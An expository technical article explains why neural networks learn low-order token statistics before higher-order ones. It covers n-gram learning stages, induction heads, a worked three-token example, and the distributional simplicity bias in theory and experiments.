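# Why neural networks learn low-order token interactions before higher-order ones

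## What it means for a token statistic to be of low or high order

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or word fragment from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Modern language models are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, on a large body of text, called the corpus. Early in training, a network's predictions roughly reflect only how common each token is. Later, they resemble those of a model based on which token tends to follow which, and then those of models that use longer contexts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports this succession in three different network architectures.

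Networks learn lower-order statistics before higher-order ones, even though the corpus contains statistics of every order from the first training step. The same sentences that show how common "the" is also show what follows "at the end of the".

Researchers have offered several explanations for why neural networks learn low-order interactions first, some borrowed from statistical physics and some from optimisation theory. These explanations are harder to compare because "order" has three meanings in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

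### Predicting the next token

During training, a network receives a stretch of text and, at every position, computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training loss is the average over positions. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit when that probability is one half and 3 bits when it is one eighth.

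For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls this first stage pretraining, which comes before training on instructions or human preferences.

The loss does not depend on the order of the statistic a model uses to make a prediction. If the model assigns a probability of one half to the actual next token, the loss on that token is 1 bit, whether the model derived the probability from token frequencies or from the whole preceding page.

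### Attention layers and induction heads

To use anything beyond the current token, a network has to move information between positions. In a transformer, the most widely used architecture, attention layers do this. Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding, and many models add a second vector that encodes its position. An attention head (a layer contains one or more) then computes a query from the current position's vector, and a key and a value from the vectors of that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key sets the weight of each position, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, define the output at position $t$ in a form equivalent to

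$$x'_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_O W_V x_s, \qquad a_{ts} \propto \exp\big((W_K x_s)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big),$$

where the four matrices $W$ consist of weights and the $a_{ts}$ sum to one. The layer adds this output to $x_t$, so later layers have access both to the original token and to whatever the head fetched.

Work on learning order often discusses a circuit of two attention heads, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The second of these, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. If a text has contained A B and then reaches A again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward, so that the position of B also records that A came before it. The induction head starts from the second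 A, finds the position whose record matches, and copies B to the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information at first, so the query has nothing to match until the first layer has copied A's identity to B's position.

Bietti and colleagues measured how much the second layer matters. They generated sequences from the character-pair frequencies of a small Shakespeare file, except that each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence. They redrew these successors for every sequence. Once a trigger had appeared, a two-layer transformer predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and about 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached around 55%.

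### Context length, interaction degree and moments

The oldest meaning of order is the length of a context. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram statistic is how often a given run occurs: unigram for n = 1, bigram for n = 2, trigram for n = 3. The mathematician Andrei Markov was already counting such runs in 1913, using the vowels and consonants of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. To turn counts into predictions, one divides:

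$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1} w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with queries to a restaurant information system, in which "want" occurs 927 times and "want to" 608 times, so the bigram probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. The number n includes the token to be predicted. A trigram model therefore looks back two tokens, and a unigram model looks back at nothing.

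Physicists count something else. The interaction degree of a dependency, or its many-body order, is the number of tokens that one must consider jointly, wherever they stand, for the dependency to be visible. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, build on this notion. Their simplest case is the two-body distribution, which gives a whole sequence $s$ the probability

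$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, U(s_i, s_j)\Big).$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the coupling between positions $i$ and $j$, $U$ depends on which two tokens stand there, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model has to fill in a missing token. Under a two-body distribution, the score of each candidate is a sum with one term for every other position, so no context token changes the effect of another. Under a three-body distribution, the sum also has a term for every pair of context tokens. A two-body model can still use a thousand tokens at once, as long as their contributions add up.

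The third meaning comes from statistics. A moment is the average of a product of input coordinates, and its order is the number of factors. In a collection of images, the mean brightness of one pixel is a moment of order one, and the average product of two pixels' brightness is of order two. To compute moments for tokens, we first have to encode each token as numbers, usually as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else.

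*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) shows that every moment of one-hot encoded text is the probability that certain tokens stand at certain positions. Take a vocabulary of two words, "apple" and "pear", and sequences of length three. "Apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The second coordinate is 1 exactly when the first word is "pear", and the fifth is 1 exactly when the third word is "apple". Their product is 1 only when both hold, so its average is the probability of finding "pear" in first place and "apple" in third. The same reasoning applies to any product of coordinates, and repeating a factor changes nothing because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. The paper also proves that if two sources of text have the same probabilities for all such combinations of up to k tokens, their embedding vectors have the same moments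 up to order k, because an embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector.

### Where the meanings come apart

A token statistic can have a low interaction degree but span many tokens. In a letter that opens with "Madam" and closes, fifty tokens later, with "faithfully", the first word makes the second more likely. Two tokens suffice to show this dependency, so its interaction degree is two, and the corresponding moment also has order two. But the shortest run of consecutive tokens that contains both words has length 51, so no bigram, trigram or 5-gram model can capture this dependency. Span and degree can also differ over short distances. If two preceding tokens each affect the next one independently, the statistic spans a trigram but its interactions have degree two.

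Belrose and colleagues use "n-gram" in two senses. Their formal definition includes scattered tokens, so a skip-gram such as "the", a gap, then "dog" counts as an n-gram. Their equivalence between n-grams and moments holds only for this broad definition. Their experiments on language models used only consecutive tokens, because of the memory and storage that skip-grams would have required. In a window of 2,048 tokens, adjacent pairs make up one in 1,024 of all pairs of positions, so finding that a model has reached its "bigram stage" does not test most second-order moments.

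Moments and interactions also differ, though less obviously. For example, a row of tokens can take the values +1 and −1, with the first set by a fair coin flip and each later token copying its left neighbour with probability 0.9 and otherwise taking the opposite value. Only neighbours interact, but the average product is 0.8 for two neighbours, 0.64 for two tokens two positions apart, and 0.64 for four tokens in a row. The last figure is a sizeable fourth-order moment, even though no interaction exceeds degree two. A high-order moment can therefore result from pairwise interactions alone, which is one reason to work with interactions directly. Rende and colleagues do this by generating synthetic copies of a dataset that keep interactions only up to a chosen degree.

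### Statistics of the corpus and statistics of the context

A second ambiguity is which text to count. A corpus n-gram is a statistic of the whole training corpus. It is the same for every input, so a model can store it in its weights. An in-context n-gram is a statistic of the model's current input, so the model must count it anew each time, without changing its weights.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, define the in-context version precisely. To predict the next token, their k-gram estimator takes the last k − 1 tokens, finds every earlier place in the input where the same k − 1 tokens occur, and reports how often each token came next. Take the input

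a b a c a b a

and ask what follows. The unigram estimator gives 4/7 to a, 2/7 to b and 1/7 to c. The bigram estimator looks at what came after each earlier a, finds b, c and b, and gives 2/3 to b, 1/3 to c and nothing to a. With so short an input, zero is too confident. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, use a Bayesian estimate that amounts to adding one to every count if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand; it gives b, c and a the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

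Edelman and colleagues chose their training data so that only this second kind of statistic helps. Every sequence comes from its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Averaged over all the tables, each token follows each other token equally often, so a model that memorised the corpus bigrams would do no better than guessing. Their transformers solve the task with "statistical induction heads", which use all earlier occurrences of the current token instead of copying from one. Bietti and colleagues mixed the two kinds. Most of their character pairs follow fixed corpus frequencies, and only the triggers require using the context.

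Natural text also contains both, and they differ more than the shared name "bigram" suggests. The rule "B followed A before, so B will follow A again" has order two by length, but its interaction degree is four because it involves the earlier A, the B after it, the present A, and the token to predict. A corpus bigram involves only two tokens. Michaelov and colleagues compare models with n-grams counted in the training corpus, whereas Edelman and colleagues and Varre and colleagues study n-grams counted in the context. Evidence that networks learn one kind of n-gram in order of length is at best indirect evidence about the other.

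### A worked example

A three-token language is enough to put numbers on all this. The first two tokens, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. The third depends on them:

$$P(s_3 = +1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.4 + 0.3\, s_2 + 0.2\, s_1 s_2).$$

The rule is the same for every sequence, so these are corpus statistics. Filling in the four combinations gives the following probabilities.

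| First token | Second token | Probability that the third is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.75 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.45 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 |

How well can one predict $s_3$? The answer depends on what the predictor has to go on, and the quantity that expresses this is the conditional entropy: the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach when it has access only to a stated part of the context. If $c$ stands for that part,

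$$H(s_3 \mid c) = -\sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{s} p(s \mid c)\, \log_2 p(s \mid c).$$

A predictor reaches this value by reporting the true probabilities given $c$; any other report costs more.

A uniform guess gives each value of $s_3$ a probability of one half and has a loss of exactly 1 bit. A predictor that uses only how common each value is can lower the loss to 0.881 bits, the entropy of a 70:30 choice, because the four probabilities in the table average 0.7. A predictor that also uses $s_2$ can do better. When $s_2$ is +1, the chance that $s_3$ is +1 is the average of 0.95 and 0.75, which is 0.85, and the entropy is 0.610 bits. When $s_2$ is −1, the chance is 0.55 and the entropy is 0.993 bits. Both cases are equally frequent, so the best loss is the average of the two entropies, 0.801 bits. A predictor with access to both tokens can use the probability in each row of the table, which lowers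 the loss to the average entropy of the four rows, 0.756 bits. This is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve, because the remaining uncertainty is random.

| What the predictor uses | Best average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform guess) | 1 |
| Frequency of each value of the third token | 0.881 |
| The second token as well | 0.801 |
| Both earlier tokens | 0.756 |

The coefficients in the rule are moments. The average of $s_3$ is 0.4, the average of $s_2 s_3$ is 0.3, and the average of $s_1 s_2 s_3$ is 0.2. The average of $s_1 s_3$ is zero, so the first token carries information about the third only in combination with the second, and a predictor given only $s_1$ cannot do better than 0.881.

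The three meanings of order agree in this language. The 0.4 term involves unigrams, degree one and a first-order moment, and the other two terms line up in the same way. The meanings stop agreeing if we replace $s_2$ with $s_1$ in the 0.3 term and leave everything else unchanged, because the pairwise dependency then skips a position. A bigram predictor gains nothing from this dependency and stays at 0.881, while a predictor that can use any single pair of tokens still reaches 0.801. Measuring the changed language with consecutive n-grams would therefore show one large drop, from 0.881 to 0.756, while measuring it by interaction degree would show two, from 0.881 to 0.801 and then to 0.756.

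In real text, loss also falls as n-gram order rises. For models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities on new text that convert to about 9.9 bits per word for unigrams, 7.4 for bigrams and 6.8 for trigrams. For the Pile, a large public training corpus, Belrose and colleagues report 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams.

A learner learns in stages if its loss falls to 0.881 and lingers there, then falls to 0.801 and lingers again. Small transformers do behave like this on suitable data. Varre and colleagues, for instance, trained one on in-context 4-grams and saw plateaus at the losses of the shorter estimators. The descending losses don't explain why the low orders are learned first, because extra information can never raise a conditional entropy. The losses therefore descend, or at worst stay level, for any data,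 including data in which the low orders hardly matter. If the three coefficients change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the four losses become 1, 0.993, 0.985 and 0.699. They still descend, but almost the entire gain comes from the last step, and these values don't imply that a learner must go through the first two.

A learner also doesn't have to pass through the intermediate predictors. Suppose it starts from the uniform guess and strengthens all three terms of the original rule together, in their correct proportions. At half strength its loss is 0.835 bits, already below the unigram value, and it later passes through 0.801 on its way to 0.756, yet it is never a unigram or bigram model. A loss value alone is therefore weak evidence for a stage. Identifying a stage requires either a pause at that value or a match between the predictions themselves. Whether a network learns in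 stages or follows this smooth path depends on which terms gradient descent fits first. That order depends on the gradient and can't be calculated from entropies.

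## The order in which language models acquire n-gram statistics

The learning order is easy to see in text written by half-trained language models. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights, on 5.1 billion tokens of English. They saved each model's weights at 222 points in training and had some of these checkpoints continue 100 text fragments. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, the models strung together common short phrases, and 86.5% of the continuations contained "of the first". By step 10,000, they generally completed sentences coherently.

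To measure this progression, Chang and colleagues took a million tokens from text the networks had not trained on and recorded the networks' loss on each token at every checkpoint. They then computed the loss on the same tokens for unigram, bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models of the training corpus. They compared the networks' losses with each n-gram model's losses using the Pearson correlation *r*, which is 1 if the paired values lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The networks correlated most strongly with the unigram model at around step 1,000. Their correlations with the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

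The five runs used different random initial weights and data orders. They agreed most at almost the same time as they matched the unigram model. Their agreement then declined slowly, reached a low near the 5-gram peak and rose again, although *r* stayed above 0.95 from step 1,000 onward. There is only one set of token frequencies to learn, but networks can probably approximate the effects of longer contexts in several ways.

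Token frequency also largely determines when a network learns to predict a particular token. Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the logarithm of the training step at which its loss had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. Frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variance in this age, and 5-gram probability added only 0.1 percentage points. For the loss late in training, frequency accounted for 27% of the variance, and 5-gram probability added another 32 percentage points.

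However, an early age of acquisition does not always mean that the model continues to predict a token well. Of 122 tokens with very low 5-gram probabilities and very early ages of acquisition, 89% reached their lowest loss within the first 1,000 steps, and their loss then rose substantially. A unigram-like model gives a common word a moderate probability even where the context makes it unlikely, so the loss on that word can rise when the model starts to use the context.

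### The same order in three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues extended this finding to 1,418 checkpoints from the following models.

| Models | Architecture | Number of weights | Corpus | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | The Pile | 10 per size up to 410 million, 1 per larger size |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | OpenWebText | 4 per size |
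| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160 million | OpenWebText | 6 |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130 million | OpenWebText | 6 |
| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169 million | OpenWebText | 6 |

Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in an internal state that they update at each token, instead of using a transformer's attention layers. Michaelov and colleagues trained the three groups of Parc models themselves, with the same tokenizer and the same text at the same steps, so that differences in data could not obscure differences between architectures or be mistaken for them.

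They tested the models on 77,999 words from web sentences that appear in neither training corpus. Each word stood fifth or later in its sentence, so at least four words preceded it. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers counted n-grams of whole words, using the corpus on which each model had trained. Many five-word runs never occur even in a very large corpus. For these they used a method called Stupid Backoff:

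$$\hat p_n(w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C(\text{previous } n-1 \text{ words},\, w)}{C(\text{previous } n-1 \text{ words})} & \text{if the run occurs in the corpus,}\\[2ex] 0.4\;\hat p_{n-1}(w) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule repeats until it either finds a run that occurs or reaches the single word. The resulting scores don't sum to one over the vocabulary, but a correlation doesn't require that.

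In every model, the correlation with n-gram log-probability peaked first for n = 1 and then for each higher n in turn, up to 5. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities that the three Parc architectures assigned to the test words correlated with one another at 0.93 or more at each step. This similarity is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on attention alone.

As the correlation with higher orders rose, the correlation with lower orders fell. Small models ended up almost as close to the 5-gram predictions as large ones, but they stayed closer to the unigram and bigram predictions. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to replace these cruder predictions with better ones.

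The timing is less regular than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, but among the Open-GPT2 models the smaller ones went through it earlier. The models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though they received about half a million tokens per step and Pythia received two million. One would expect the opposite if models learned high orders late only because they had not yet been trained on enough text, but the corpora and training settings also differ, so the comparison isn't clean. Each Pythia checkpoint has roughly twice the step number of the one before, so the position of each peak is uncertain by about a factor of two.

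### Three heuristics and 98% of the variance

Michaelov and colleagues also tested whether the models favour words similar in meaning to their context. They used word vectors from fastText, which learns them from the contexts in which words appear, and compared the test word's vector with the average vector of the words before it. With vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, the correlation between similarity and model log-probability peaked at the same time as the unigram correlation. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was weaker and peaked at about the same time as the trigram correlation.

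Word frequency probably explains much of this difference. The Common Crawl similarities correlate with unigram log-probability at 0.67 to 0.69, and the Wikipedia similarities at only 0.34 to 0.35. A model that had learned nothing about meaning would therefore appear sensitive to the Common Crawl similarities because it assigned higher probability to common words.

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint, predicting the model's log-probability for a word from the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability and its similarity to the context. Each coefficient gives the effect of one predictor with the other two held fixed. At first the unigram coefficient rose steeply while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. The unigram coefficient then fell as the 5-gram coefficient climbed, and both levelled off. Similarity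 kept a positive coefficient after the earliest steps, and most of the difference between the two sets of vectors disappeared. So word frequency and 5-grams don't fully explain the models' preference for words related to the context.

In the regression, the three heuristics explain the most variance in the models' log-probabilities when the unigram coefficient peaks, while the models are still predicting mostly from word frequency. The share explained at that point ranges from 86% to 98% across models. It then drops sharply, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but stays above 50%.

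The evidence is also limited because the Mamba and RWKV models are small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and none of the n-grams is longer than five words.

### Comparing whole distributions

The correlations use a single number per position, the log-probability of the word that came next. A model could match an n-gram model on that word and differ on all the others. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, instead compared whole next-word distributions, using a transformer with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

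Nguyen's rules use up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps a token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything, then looks up what followed the matching runs in the training corpus. For "the tired dog", one rule looks for "the", any token, "dog". With seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules. For every prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution $q$ came closest to the model's distribution $p$, measured by the variational distance

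$$d(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_{w} |p(w) - q(w)|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Early in training the model's predictions moved closer to the rules. With rules limited to four tokens or fewer, the distance later began to grow again, while with six or seven tokens it kept shrinking to the end of training. The shift from short contexts to longer ones therefore doesn't depend on scoring only the correct word.

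On new text, the best-fitting rule and the trained model agreed on the most likely next token 78% of the time for a model trained on TinyStories and 65% of the time for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When Nguyen instead measured each rule's fit by its largest difference from the model in any single token's probability, agreement rose to 79% and 68%. These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose the rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. A fixed method that always uses the longest recent context found in the corpus agreed with the models only 57% and 44% of the time. Nguyen therefore presents the rules as descriptions of the predictions, not as explanations of how the model makes them.

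Because of the wildcards, Nguyen's rules can capture dependencies between tokens that are not adjacent, which the n-grams in the other two studies cannot. But Nguyen sorted the rules by how far back they reach, so a rule that uses only the token seven places back falls in the same group as a rule that uses all of the last seven tokens. The results therefore concern context length, like those of Chang and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues. They don't show whether the models learn interactions between two tokens before interactions among three.

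### Why n-gram orders overlap

A bigram probability already contains a unigram probability. To see this, write the conditional probability of token $b$ after token $a$ as $p(a,b)/p(a)$, then multiply and divide by $p(b)$:

$$\log p(b \mid a) = \log p(b) + \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The last term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two tokens. It is positive if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and negative if they do so less often. Repeating the step for tokens further back gives

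$$\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-k} \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Each term in the sum is the change in log-probability from considering one more token, given all the nearer ones. The trigram log-probability is the unigram term plus the first two PMI terms.

The predictions of a model that has learned only token frequencies will correlate with n-gram probabilities of every order. In the data of Chang and colleagues, 5-gram log-probability correlates with log-frequency at 0.63, so a pure unigram model's predictions would show that correlation without using any context. Backoff increases the overlap between orders because it scores an unseen five-token sequence using a lower-order probability with a penalty.

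The three-token language from the worked example shows how much we can still learn from a correlation. The table gives the correlation between each predictor's log-probabilities for the third token and those of the exact unigram, bigram and trigram models.

| Predictor | With unigram | With bigram | With trigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram model | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Bigram model | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
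| Trigram model | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| All three terms at half strength | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A learner that moves from the first row to the second and then the third produces successive peaks like those in real models. Its correlation with the unigram model falls even though it still uses the unigram term in full. The learner in the last row, which strengthens all three terms together, correlates best with the trigram model from the start, so it produces no early unigram peak. The successive peaks in real models are therefore good evidence against this kind of uniform growth, despite the overlap between orders.

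### Probing the terms separately

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition to study what two Pythia models represent internally. They trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the entries in the model's internal vector for a token. The probes estimated the token's log-probability given zero, one or two preceding tokens, and the PMI terms on their own. The researchers counted n-grams in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested the probes on n-grams left out of probe training. The table shows the share of variance that the best layer's probe explained at the end of pretraining.

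| Quantity | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Bigram PMI alone | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Trigram PMI alone | 0.157 | 0.179 |

In the 1-billion-weight model, the probe predicts the full log-probabilities of trigrams almost as well as those of bigrams, but it recovers very little of what the third token adds. Most of the 0.764 must therefore come from the lower-order terms. The probe may recover so little partly because the PMI estimates it is trained to predict are noisy for rare trigrams. A linear probe would also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

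Wang and colleagues then compared these internal measurements with the models' predictions. The 410-million-weight model's predictions were closest to the unigram distribution at step 256, and the larger model's at step 128. Both then moved away from it, but the probes could still read unigram log-probability from the internal vectors about as well as before. The models had kept the frequency information and begun to combine it with other information. This agrees with the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, in which the unigram coefficient falls after its peak but never reaches zero. Even late in training, the models give common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics imply.

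The same study offers a first hint about the gradient's role. At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal vectors pointed along each probe's direction, then subtracted the result for a control probe trained on randomly assigned targets. For most of the 12 quantities they tested, including grammatical and semantic ones, this measure stayed near zero during the first 32 steps. It began to rise at step 16 for unigram and bigram log-probability, but stayed near zero throughout training for trigram PMI in the larger model. Since bigram log-probability includes the unigram term, the early rise for bigrams may reflect frequency alone. The measure also doesn't show that the model uses these directions to make its predictions.

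### Peaks in correlation and plateaus in the loss

A model's loss can keep falling while its correlation with an n-gram model stays the same, because correlation ignores scale. A correlation peak therefore need not mark a pause in training. A model that understates all the differences between tokens' log-probabilities by the same factor correlates perfectly with the unigram model but has a higher loss. In the three-token language, a model that always gives +1 a probability of 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the unigram model, which gives it 0.7. Its loss is 0.912 bits, compared with 0.881 for the unigram model. As the probability of +1 rises from just above 0.5 to 0.7, the loss falls steadily while the correlation stays at 1.

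A correlation peak is the point after which the model's predictions become less like a given n-gram model's. The loss can still be falling quickly then. In the five GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues, the average loss fell smoothly and almost identically while the correlations peaked one after another. Measuring how close a model is to an n-gram model requires comparing distributions or losses directly, as Belrose and colleagues did when they measured Pythia's loss on synthetic n-gram text.

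Although the average loss changes smoothly, Chang and colleagues also found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. The same token followed a similar course in different runs, and a typical token's loss curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Because each run received the data in a different order, particular training examples can't explain the sudden changes that the runs share. Chang and colleagues conclude that networks can learn some things only after they have learned others.

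That conclusion doesn't establish that models must learn bigrams before trigrams. A network might need the lower-order terms before it can learn the higher-order ones, or it might learn all of them independently, with the lower orders growing faster. Either would produce the same sequence of peaks. Michaelov and colleagues observe that scores on standard benchmarks mostly improve after the models have learned 5-grams, but they leave open whether a model must follow this sequence to improve on them.

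## The distributional simplicity bias: low moments before high moments

Suppose a corpus had trigram structure but no bigram structure. If networks learn each order independently but learn lower orders faster, a network would learn these trigrams at about the usual time. If learning the higher orders depends on learning the lower ones first, it would take much longer. Nobody can run this experiment on ordinary English, but both cases occur in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, and theorists can work out when each one occurs.

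Much of this work started with images. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that a classifier first distinguishes its inputs using low-order statistics, such as the mean and covariance of each class, and uses higher-order statistics only later in training. They called this the distributional simplicity bias. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

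### The bias in a single neuron and in image classifiers

Refinetti and colleagues could derive the order by hand for one artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies each input coordinate $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results up to a number $\lambda$ (with a fixed scaling), and passes $\lambda$ through a smooth S-shaped function. It has to sort inputs into two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first two coordinates of an input lie in one of two rectangles, depending on its class, and the remaining coordinates are noise. Expanding the S-shaped function in powers of $\lambda$ turns the average change of each weight into a series,

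$$\tau\, \dot w_i = \sum_{k \ge 0} \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^k x_i\,(\gamma_k - \tilde\beta_{k+1}\, y)\big],$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning and the constants $\gamma_k$ and $\tilde\beta_{k+1}$ come from the expansion. Since $\lambda$ is itself a sum of input coordinates, each further power of it puts one more coordinate into the average. Term $k$ therefore contains moments of order $k+1$.

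With only the first term, the weights align with the difference between the two class means. The second term brings in the covariance and turns the weights towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule that corrects the difference in means for the spread within each class. The third term adds no statistical information. The fourth brings in the fourth cumulant, the part of the fourth-order moments that lower orders don't account for, which turns the weights towards the line that separates the rectangles perfectly. In simulations, the neuron aligned first with the difference in means and then moved towards the discriminant. Its decision boundary was always a straight line, so the function it computed never became more complex, although the statistics that determined the line did.

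Deep networks don't allow such a derivation, so Refinetti and colleagues used synthetic images that imitate real ones. They trained one copy of ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another copy on random images that shared only the mean and covariance of each class. For about the first 50 training steps, the two copies classified real photographs equally accurately. With two more realistic sets of synthetic images, which also contained higher-order statistics, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. These two figures can't be assigned to particular orders, because no distribution has nonzero cumulants up to a chosen order above two and none beyond it. A network pretrained on another image collection went through the same sequence, so random initial weights can't be the only cause.

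The match lasts 2,000 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation. On that explanation, any smooth model is nearly linear in its weights at the start of training, then nearly quadratic, and so on, and this alone would expose it to the data's moments one order at a time. But Refinetti and colleagues point out that the approximation fails early in networks that learn their own features, while the agreement between real and synthetic data continued for most of training.

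The bias also appears outside classification. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from images, the task behind many image generators. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on real images as on random images with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss became lower on the real ones.

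### How many examples each order needs

A series of terms shows which statistics are available to a learner, but not how long the learner takes to start using them. To study learning time, theorists consider inputs with $d$ coordinates that differ from noise along a single direction $v$. Training has to turn a neuron's weight vector $w$ towards $v$. The overlap $m = w \cdot v$ measures progress, where both vectors have length one, so $m = 1$ when they coincide. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so training starts with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$.

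Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that the shape of the loss near $m = 0$ settles how many examples the neuron needs. There the average loss has the form

$$L(m) \approx L(0) - c\, m^k,$$

and they call $k$ the information exponent. A step of size $\delta/d$ changes the overlap by about $(\delta/d)\,c\,k\,m^{k-1}$ on average. For $k=1$ the push doesn't depend on $m$, and about $d$ steps suffice. For $k=2$ it is proportional to $m$, so the overlap grows exponentially and needs about $d \log d$ steps. For $k \ge 3$ the initial push is so weak that the overlap needs about $(d/\delta)\, d^{(k-2)/2}$ steps to grow noticeably. The noise in single examples would drown this push unless $\delta$ is also as small as $d^{-(k-2)/2}$. Together these two factors give about $d^{\,k-1}$ steps.

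Each step here uses a new example, so the formulas for the number of steps also give the number of examples. Ignoring constants, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 examples for $k=1$, 7,000 for $k=2$, a million for $k=3$ and a billion for $k=4$. For any $k$ of 2 or more, gradient descent uses nearly all of these examples before the overlap becomes noticeable.

Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, tied this exponent to the order of a statistic. Their learner has to distinguish noise from inputs with structure in two directions, $u$ and $v$. Along $u$, the inputs vary more than noise does, so they differ from noise in their covariance. Along $v$, they cluster around two values but vary exactly as much as noise, so the lowest-order cumulant that differs is the fourth. A single neuron finds $u$ after somewhat more than $d \log^2 d$ examples. With small enough steps,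 it cannot find $v$ with far fewer than $d^3$ examples.

The exact powers of $d$ depend on the learner. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which neural networks learned from fourth and higher cumulants with about $d^2$ examples. With that many examples, random features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network, did no better than guessing. Even the neural networks needed far more examples than learning from the covariance requires.

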